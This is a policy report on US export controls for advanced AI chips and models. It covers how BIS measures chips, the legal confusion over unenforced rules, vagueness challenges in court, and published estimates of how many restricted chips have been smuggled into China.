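# Objections to US Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Models: Vagueness, Enforcement, Reach Abroad and Cost to American Firms

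## What do US export controls on AI chips and models cover?

US export controls on artificial intelligence require sellers to get a federal license before sending certain advanced computer chips, or machines that contain them, to particular countries or companies, or for particular uses. Most of these chips are processors for data centers, where AI companies train their models and run them for customers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. The controls date from October 2022 and mainly target China. The government has rewritten them repeatedly since then, and has twice extended them to AI models.

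### Who writes the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology that mostly have both military and civilian uses. BIS's legal authority for them comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As BIS notes in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Act lets it keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and change the rules without first publishing a proposal or asking for comments.

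BIS has issued most big chip rules as "interim final rules", which take effect at once or within weeks, and has taken comments afterwards. When companies complained about this, BIS (2023) answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. That is a fair answer for a rule that tightens controls, but it doesn't explain why BIS also issued the January 2026 rule, which loosened them, without proposing it first.

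BIS is not always the real author, either. Its press release for the latest big rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI, so recent rules speak of "SI chips".)

### What counts as an export

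The EAR's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. An item that passes through another country counts as an export to its final destination, so the law treats the sale of a server sent to China through Malaysia as an export to China.

The duty to get a license can also apply after the first sale, to reexports and in-country transfers. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 CFR § 734.2* (2014) defined a *reexport* as a shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within one foreign country. If a distributor in Singapore sends a controlled server to India, that is a reexport. Selling it to another firm in Singapore is an in-country transfer. These rules apply even if neither the buyer nor the seller is American. Two other rules, the foreign direct product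 rule and the de minimis rule, determine when a chip from a foreign factory falls under the EAR.

The EAR treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports, called *deemed exports*. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip technology or source code to an employee who is a Chinese citizen, that counts as an export to China. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines the country. BIS exempts US citizens and permanent residents, as well as people with protected status, as it explains in *Deemed Exports*. The rule covers source code, which programmers read and edit, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs.

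For most of this period, renting a chip did not count as any of these things. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still use the same chip in somebody else's data center. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring licenses for chips that go to data centers with large Chinese customers.

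### Control by item, by user and by use

A license requirement can depend on the item, the recipient, or what the recipient will do with the item. A seller has to comply with all three kinds of requirement.

BIS controls exports by item through the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number, a technical description and a set of destinations. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and the high-bandwidth memory beside them. Entry 4A090 covers computers and other equipment that contain such chips. The countries covered have changed several times. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored the license requirement for three of the EAR's country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. One of those groups, Country Group D:5, lists the countries under a US arms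 embargo, including China. BIS considers Macau separately from China but usually treats it the same way.

Some controls depend on who the buyer is, wherever it is located. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to a license requirement. A broader requirement has applied to AI chips since November 17, 2023, and covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. It therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt, even though Germany is not a D:5 country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how some in the industry began to doubt that this requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a later rule. BIS had to restate the requirement in May 2026.

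Under end-use controls, an exporter needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that an item will go into a weapons program or, in China, a supercomputer. BIS's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, also required licenses for certain work by "US persons" that supports advanced chip production in China, even if they ship nothing themselves.

A sale of AI servers to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia now needs a license because of where the data center is and because of who owns it, and it may also need one because of who its customers are.

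Exporters that need a license may still get one, and their chances depend on the review policy. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS and the other agencies that review applications refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. BIS also adopted a *presumption of approval* in 2023 for many sales outside the arms-embargo countries. The review policy affects whether exporters apply at all. When BIS moved one class of chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

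That change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that orders these chips from the United States for Shanghai therefore gets case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Frankfurt faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. A chip shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Shanghai also faces a presumption of denial, so the seller has to bring it to the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests samples from the shipment. The seller must certify that American customers will suffer no delay, and its exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.

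### How BIS measures a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its *total processing performance*, or TPP. BIS sets out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and these steps make up most of an AI model's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets normally count them that way too, so TPP is usually the datasheet speed times the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's score differs by bit length, the highest score counts.

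Chipmakers often advertise speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, but BIS counts only the speed without it. Nvidia (2023) lists its H200 chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second and notes that this assumes sparsity. The speed without sparsity is half that, 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figure gives the same result (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8). Nvidia lists the same speeds for the version of the older H100 that mounts directly on the server board, so its TPP is also 15,832.

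The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia built for China to fit under the limits. Tom's Hardware lists the H20's speed without sparsity as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 148 by the bit length of 16 gives 2,368.

BIS also uses a second number, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. It catches smaller chips that fall short on total performance but that a buyer could simply purchase in larger numbers. The October 2023 thresholds, still in force, work like this:

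- Entry 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- Entry 3A090.b covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Both entries exclude chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. This exempts most gaming hardware.

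The January 2026 rule added a different pair of limits. A chip can get case-by-case review for China only if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory, is under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 thresholds | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Over three times the 4,800 line | Under both |
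| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Over three times the 4,800 line | Under both |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Just outside 3A090.b | Under both |

The H20 falls 32 points, or a little over 1 percent, below the 2,400 threshold. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*, its density is 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia plainly designed the chip to stay under the thresholds. The Trump administration still blocked its export to China in April 2025, then allowed it again in July, without changing the thresholds.

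The sparsity footnote matters because the H200 would score 31,664 at Nvidia's headline speed, well outside the January 2026 limits.

The table also shows that TPP does not measure memory speed or capacity. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, and memory speed often limits performance when a company runs a finished model for users. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The January 2026 limits account for memory speed, but the older thresholds for 3A090.a and 3A090.b still do not.

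### How the rules have changed

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS imposes the first controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China. |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites the chip thresholds, adds more countries, and covers Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for chips and a control on some model weights. |
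| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. |
| May 2026 | BIS states that foreign units of Chinese-headquartered companies still need licenses. |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licenses before foreign persons can use two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. |
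| November 2026 | BIS adds controls on remote access and on shipments to five more countries, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, have the least coverage. The AI Diffusion Rule gave them their own entry on the Control List, but BIS never enforced that entry, and the November 2026 rule deleted it. The whole AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for about 18 months after the government had disowned it, which partly explains the confusion that BIS had to clear up in May 2026.

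### What the controls are for, and who objects

In 2023 BIS said the controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. It reasoned that AI models trained on these chips can help design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) it added cyber-espionage and disinformation to the list of dangers. BIS has also always aimed to keep American companies ahead, and it justified the January 2026 opening to China by the security benefits of US leadership in AI. These aims can conflict, because a sale to China earns money for an American chip designer but also gives a Chinese lab more computing power. Much of the argument is about which effect is larger.

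Lawyers and companies that have to comply say the rules are too vague and complicated to follow with confidence. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the chip entry.

Both critics and supporters of the controls complain that they are hard to enforce. Some critics think leaks make the controls pointless, while supporters in Congress and at think tanks cite the same leaks as a reason to tighten the controls. BIS has lately sided with the supporters, at least on rented chips.

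Foreign governments object that the United States is regulating business between other countries. Morrison Foerster reports that US partners and allies, along with industry, protested before the US retreated from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS replies that computing power built on American technology remains a US security concern wherever the data center is.

Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association (the American chipmakers' trade group) and some economists argue that the controls hurt American firms more than Chinese ones. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that lost sales leave American firms with less to spend on research, while Chinese investment in homegrown chips speeds up. Defenders of the controls dispute both claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't catch Nvidia and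 that the controls should stay. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that if memory makers can't expand the supply of advanced memory, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s for American customers. The January 2026 rule requires sellers to certify that no such delay will occur.

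## Are the rules too vague to follow?

People who call the chip rules vague make at least three complaints. Some say the wording is unclear, so a careful seller can read a rule and still not know what to do. Others say the rules' legal status was unclear, because for about 18 months companies could not be sure which rules were in force. Others object that BIS makes rules in private letters that a company's competitors never see. BIS answers the complaint about wording fairly well, the one about letters partly, and the one about legal status poorly.

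### One sale to a reseller

The performance limits are mostly clear. An engineer can work out a chip's TPP from its datasheet in a minute. The rules about customers are less clear, because many duties under the EAR depend on the *knowledge standard*. Under this standard, a seller is liable for what it knew and for what it had reason to know, including warning signs it ignored.

BIS explains how to meet this standard in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, which sets out six steps and gives 29 examples of warning signs, or *red flags*. BIS added 11 more red flags for AI chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

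Suppose an American manufacturer gets an order for 50 servers, each with eight H200 chips, from a reseller in Germany. The reseller opened in 2024 and plans to sell the servers to European data centers, but it has not found all its buyers yet. Shipping the servers to Germany does not by itself require a license, but the manufacturer needs one if the company that ends up with them has its ultimate parent in China.

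The manufacturer starts by looking for red flags. One is that the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, which is true of this reseller because it did not exist then. An older company might also raise a red flag, because BIS lists another for customers that did receive such chips before October 2022 and have received significantly more since. The industry took off after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the two flags together apply to nearly every growing buyer and do little to help the manufacturer identify suspicious ones.

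An unknown installation address is another red flag. Yet in the same document BIS suggests asking customers what they will do with the chips, and one of the answers it offers is that they will keep them in stock, which is normal for a reseller. BIS is more direct in the supplement, where it treats uncertainty about the final user as a red flag and names AI chips among the items whose users a seller would typically know. But its example is a distributor with no factory that orders chipmaking equipment. Suppliers usually customize or install that equipment, so they would normally know where it was going. A server can go to whoever buys it next, so its manufacturer has to guess how far the example applies.

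The manufacturer can take the customer's word unless it sees a red flag, in which case it has to ask questions. BIS suggests getting a copy of the business license, the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters, a signed statement about the final user, and a written assurance from the data center that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. BIS also calls it a best practice to visit the site or hire an independent auditor, though in the German sale there is no data center to visit yet. BIS doesn't say how much of this checking is enough.

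The manufacturer may not tell its sales staff to avoid topics that could turn up bad news, a practice BIS calls self-blinding. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as known to the whole firm. If a salesperson hears at a trade fair that the reseller's main backer is in Shenzhen, the manufacturer may be liable even if its compliance office didn't know.

After asking its questions, the manufacturer has to reassess everything it knows. If the answers explain the red flags, it can ship. Suppose the reseller names three buyers, and two of them are young companies with hardly any presence online, which is itself a red flag. Two honest compliance officers could disagree about whether that answer explains the problem or adds to it. If the manufacturer ships and BIS later decides that the flags were still unexplained, the manufacturer risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of a violation. If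 it still has doubts, BIS tells it to drop the sale or submit the facts, usually as a license application, and wait.

Following all the steps does not guarantee that a company is safe, either. BIS notes that its guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so a company cannot use it as a defense. BIS also warns foreign companies that it may put them on the Entity List, even if they have broken no rule, for training AI models for Chinese customers when those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

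BIS does write precise rules where it can. One red flag for chip factories depends on whether a product has high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, and BIS gives two ways to count the transistors. Another covers a building connected to an advanced chip factory by a bridge or tunnel. A customer's honesty can't be measured that way, and smugglers could use a complete checklist to learn which papers to forge. The standard also works well enough in easy cases. A seller whose customer refuses to name its parent company knows what to do. Sellers have to guess when a reseller is new or a customer's answers are incomplete, and a competent smuggler would try to look like that kind of customer.

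### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

The confusion over legal status began with how the rules were drafted. BIS first put the November 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies in § 744.23 of the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the part about the most powerful chips to § 742.6, where it became part of a new worldwide license requirement, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

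It was unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied. If a company ignored everything the AI Diffusion Rule had changed, the 2023 requirement was back in its old section. But if the company ignored only the new worldwide requirement, it lost the 2023 requirement as well, because the new one now contained it. BIS did not publicly settle the question for a year.

BIS did try to clean up the regulations. On February 26, 2026, it sent the White House a rule for review meant to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but withdrew the submission about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

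Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept buying chips through foreign units in places like Malaysia. Reuters reported a supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved this way, though nobody has a firm count (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). An unsigned paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether BIS's announcement was itself such a rule. The Commerce Department argued that it had only started a process, and that the press release told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published on May 12.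 It found that BIS had made a final decision to stop enforcing an entire rule, which changed the rights and duties of everyone the rule covered. BIS therefore needed to send the announcement to Congress first, and the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO also noted that BIS had "announced" the rescission on its website but only "initiated" it in the PDF of the same press release.

GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight said in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO's decision added to the confusion. A company planning a large sale to an Indian data center with no Chinese connection faced a regulation that required a license, a promise from BIS not to enforce it, and a GAO finding that the promise could not formally take effect. Pillsbury (2026), another law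 firm, told its clients that no legally valid action exempted them from complying.

On May 31, 2026, BIS finally said that sellers still needed licenses for Chinese-owned buyers, and had needed them since November 2023. It said its non-enforcement policy had only ever covered other customers.

Critics took the guidance to mean that BIS was closing a gap it had created, and that the earlier sales had been legal. In a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, blamed the gap on BIS's decision not to enforce some of its rules. GAO's account gives the critics some support, since less than three weeks before the guidance it had described the policy as a "blanket" one that applied to all parties. BIS denied that anything had changed, and its spokesperson told reporters that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been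 in place since 2023". Some lawyers agreed with BIS. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes the requirement as fully in force despite the announcement of May 2025.

BIS has the better legal argument. The published regulations required a license for these sales throughout the period, first in one section and then in the other, and a promise not to enforce a rule does not make it legal to break it. The critics' reading also leads to a result that probably no one intended. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement only for the most powerful chips, so a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones.

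BIS's position is much worse on fair warning. It left a reasonable doubt about its main anti-China rule unresolved for a year, when a paragraph of guidance could have settled it. The guidance it did issue suggests that it knew the past sales were awkward. BIS pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, but it also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide".

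The formal rescission in November 2026 settled which rules apply now, but it may not have settled questions about the past. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that rented computing power to Chinese companies.

### Rules made by letter

BIS can also send a single company an *is-informed letter*, which requires it to get a license for a particular product, customer or use. The letter binds the company as soon as it arrives, and BIS does not normally publish it. BIS used such letters in August 2022 to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it issued the first chip rule.

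The best-known letter concerns the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit under the October 2023 limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China or to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, and five days later it said the requirement would apply indefinitely. The public found out because Nvidia had to tell its investors. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

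BIS's letter named the chip and the destinations, so Nvidia could hardly call it vague, but the company could complain about the lack of warning. It had designed a chip to meet the published limits, then lost billions of dollars over a limit that BIS had not published. A startup working on a rival chip for China would have had to learn the new limit from Nvidia's filing. Because a letter binds only the company that receives it, two firms could in principle sell the same chip to the same customer, and only one would need a license.

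Letters also gave Nvidia an advantage while the rules on foreign units of Chinese companies were unclear. Tolomia reports that when BIS published its guidance in May 2026, an Nvidia official told Reuters the guidance made no difference to the company because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, therefore had a written answer while smaller sellers were paying lawyers to guess what the rules required.

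The argument for letters is that they work quickly. BIS has said that slow rulemaking lets Chinese buyers stockpile, and a letter leaves them no time to do so. That justifies imposing a limit privately at first, but not leaving it unpublished a month later, when buyers can no longer stockpile. The administration reversed the H20 limit in July 2025, so it never appeared in the regulations.

BIS had to send Congress its public announcement, but it probably doesn't have to send letters addressed to a single company, such as Nvidia. The Congressional Review Act does not cover rules that an agency addresses to one identified company, as GAO explains in its decision on the press release. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models likewise concerned one company's products.

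### How courts treat the complaint

A criminal law violates the Fifth Amendment if it is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids, or so vague that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Defendants in export cases have often argued that the rules fail this test, and they have nearly always lost.

The most useful court case for AI chips involves much older electronics. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, a company that bought parts from American suppliers and shipped them through Hong Kong to customers in China. Wei always wrote on the export forms that the parts needed no license, and the company had never applied for one. A jury convicted both of them over two kinds of parts, phase shifters and signal converters. Phase shifters are small chips that adjust the timing of radio waves, and the government said the ones Chitron shipped were on the Munitions List, the State Department's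 list of military items. The signal converters were on the Commerce Control List, where BIS now lists AI chips.

The Munitions List entry covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for military electronics, unless they were "in normal commercial use". Wu and Wei said that nobody could tell from this whether a phase shifter was on the list. Chief Judge Lynch (2013), writing for the appeals court in *US v. Wu*, accepted that their argument had some force for ordinary people. But Wu and Wei ran a business worth tens of millions of dollars, and courts expect a business to look up the law before it acts. They could also have asked the State Department for a ruling, and their suppliers had warned them, in price quotes and other documents, that these parts might need a license. Outside free-speech cases, a court considers only whether the law was unclear to the defendant in front of it, so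 someone who plainly broke the law can't argue that it would be unclear in other people's cases.

The requirement of intent further weakened their argument. The law punished only "willful" violations, so an exporter who made an honest mistake had committed no crime. Wu had not made an honest mistake, since he had told an employee that the key was "to avoid submitting end user information".

The government's own experts had disagreed about the phase shifters. The Commerce Department classified them in 2002 as civilian parts with military uses. A Defense Department committee said in 2003 that they belonged under the arms rules, but never published its advice. The State Department ruled on one of the two models in December 2007, 18 months after Chitron had shipped it. Lynch reasoned that a clear rule can still produce close calls, so this did not make the law vague. She compared the disagreement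 to two police officers getting different measurements of the same shotgun barrel.

The court did throw out the two convictions over the phase shifters, but it did so because the trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's later rulings without question. Lynch held that the government cannot decide after the fact that an earlier act was illegal and keep the jury from deciding that question. The convictions over the converters stood. The list already covered converters that work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius, and anyone could compare that range with the manufacturer's datasheet. The district court later re-sentenced Wu to 84 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Illegally Exporting Military Electronics Components*, down from 97.

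Lynch cited similar rulings from four other federal appeals courts. Defendants have also argued that the rules are too complicated, which is closer to what chip companies say. According to the Export Law Blog, one of two men who had packed cameras in their luggage argued that he would have needed to read a statute, an executive order and two regulations together to learn that he was committing a crime. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011.

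The limits on AI chips look a lot like the limits on the converters, so a constitutional challenge to the chip limits would very likely fail. A challenge to the knowledge standard would probably fail too. The Supreme Court has distinguished between a law that is unclear about what the government must prove and one that is clear but requires proof of a fact that is hard to prove. The law is clear that prosecutors would have to prove what the manufacturer knew about its German reseller, even though that would be hard.

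A trial over the sales to foreign units of Chinese companies between May 2025 and May 2026 would be more interesting. Prosecutors could cite a published license requirement in force on the day of the sale. The seller would cite BIS's press release and say it had honestly believed no license was necessary. Under the reasoning in *Wu*, BIS could not decide the matter for the jury by issuing guidance afterwards. A conviction looks unlikely without emails like Wu's.

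Prosecutors must prove willfulness to obtain prison sentences or criminal fines, but BIS can also impose civil penalties, and for most violations it does not have to prove intent. These criminal cases therefore offer little reassurance to an honest company that guessed wrong, because a civil penalty is its more realistic risk.

### Why companies can't simply sue

In most areas of regulation, a company that finds a rule unclear or unreasonable can challenge it before breaking it. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to ask for comments before they adopt a rule, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary rules. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from both provisions.

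Congress limited court challenges to export controls because courts are poorly placed to judge what a chip would do for a foreign military, and because a lawsuit could freeze a control while buyers stocked up. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave it, but those cases are much harder to win. In practice, a company that doesn't understand a rule can ask BIS, give up the sale, or go ahead and risk having to defend itself later. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem for companies here than it would be in, say, environmental law.

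### Chips built to fit the limits

BIS's best reply to all this is that whenever it has drawn a precise line, Nvidia has built a chip just beneath it.

The October 2022 rule covered a data center chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculated the score much as it now calculates TPP. Link speed mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of connected chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. For China, Nvidia sold versions called the A800 and H800, which had the same processing speed but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

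| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Not covered | Not covered |

The slower links did not make these chips harmless. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

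BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023, dropping the one on link speed and adding one on performance density. In *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the new rules as closing loopholes and noted press reports that BIS would update them at least once a year. Nvidia then designed the H20, which went back to full-speed links. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned publicly that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit in a way that let China do advanced AI, she would control it the next day. The government did not control the H20 until April 2025, when it did so by letter.

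This history explains why BIS wants some power that isn't tied to published numbers. But Nvidia did what the rules allowed, and if BIS had set the limits where the danger began, a chip below them would have been fine to sell. The problem in 2022 was that BIS measured the wrong thing, and a vaguer rule would not have fixed that. Raimondo's warning, taken literally, also meant that companies could not safely design chips to any published limit, which removes much of the reason to publish one.

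The reply doesn't answer the other complaints. Clearly stating whether a rule is in force wouldn't help anyone design a chip to get around it. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for a year and a half, and if anything this made the controls easier to get around.

### What would make the rules clearer

A company can ask BIS for an *advisory opinion* on whether a planned deal needs a license. BIS specifically accepts such an opinion as settling one red flag, the one about connected chip factories. But BIS can change its mind. Its 2009 opinion on renting out computing power held for almost 18 years, and a large industry grew up around it. Then the November 2026 rule gave data centers with large Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a license. Other departments can also disagree with the Commerce Department, as they did in the *Wu* case over phase shifters that Commerce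 had classified in writing.

A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects anyone who stays within it. The AI Diffusion Rule had one for small orders. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, sellers could ship chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H200s, to any one recipient each year without a license. The German order of 400 chips would have come to about 6.3 million. A numerical limit like this leaves much less to judgment. But as with any precise limit, a buyer can set up several companies and keep each of them under it. The relief for "bona fide" data center operators, by contrast, is too vague for anyone to tell who qualifies.

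BIS can also approve users in advance. Once it has vetted a data center, sellers can ship there without a separate license each time. BIS has taken a similar approach to chip designers. In January 2025, after companies had asked for clearer procedures, it issued a rule requiring chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is on an approved or authorized list or they can show otherwise. This is far clearer than a list of red flags, but it leaves some uncertainty. Authorized designers fill in BIS's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, on which BIS notes that the questions are "not an exhaustive list" of what they have to check. The confusion over legal status also extends to this rule. McGuire argued in May 2026 that factories such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to make these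 extra checks, and that BIS's new guidance had not fixed the problem.

Advance approval would probably help most with the German sale. If BIS had already vetted the data centers that might buy the servers, the manufacturer could ship only to those and would not have to guess about the reseller's other contacts. But someone has to do the vetting, and large cloud companies are likely to get through it sooner than small ones.

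BIS could have resolved the doubt over legal status much more simply, with a notice like the one it used in November 2025 to suspend a different rule, on companies owned by firms on the Entity List. That notice, published in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, listed the affected parts of the regulations and gave the suspension's start and end dates.

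## How many restricted chips reach China anyway?

Clearer rules would help honest sellers but would not stop smugglers, who have moved many restricted chips into China, though nobody knows exactly how many. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. By the end of 2025, it estimates, smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

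These figures are in *H100-equivalents*, which compare chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the number of physical chips is lower.

### Smuggling, buying and renting

Public debate often lumps together several ways for a Chinese company to get restricted chips, or the use of them.

| Route | Where the chips are | Allowed under US rules? |
|---|---|---|
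| Smuggling | China | No |
| Buying chips that BIS allows or licenses, such as most H20s | China | Yes |
| Buying through a foreign unit of a Chinese company | Outside China | Only with a license, though BIS left this in doubt until May 2026 |
| Renting chips in a foreign data center | Outside China | Mostly yes, until the November 2026 rule |

Epoch AI's estimate covers only smuggling into China. China also legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The hundreds of thousands of chips that a supply-chain source described to Reuters went to foreign units of Chinese companies. Those sales may have broken the rules, but they aren't evidence that the chips entered China.

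One company can use more than one route. A data center operator in Malaysia can rent out some of its chips and quietly ship the rest to China, and an outsider could not tell from its purchases which chips it had shipped.

### Estimates built from known cases

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an early estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggler. One uses shell companies to buy small lots from resellers, and the other sets up a real cloud company as a front, buys in bulk and sends part of each order to China. CNAS ran the model many times with different guesses for the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

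The guesses came mostly from six news outlets' reports of large-scale smuggling. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable, which seems right because sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both ends of the trade. For the first half, it added up chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also considered rates from 10 to 80 percent, a range that changes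 the result eightfold.

For the other half, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, so this half barely narrows the estimate.

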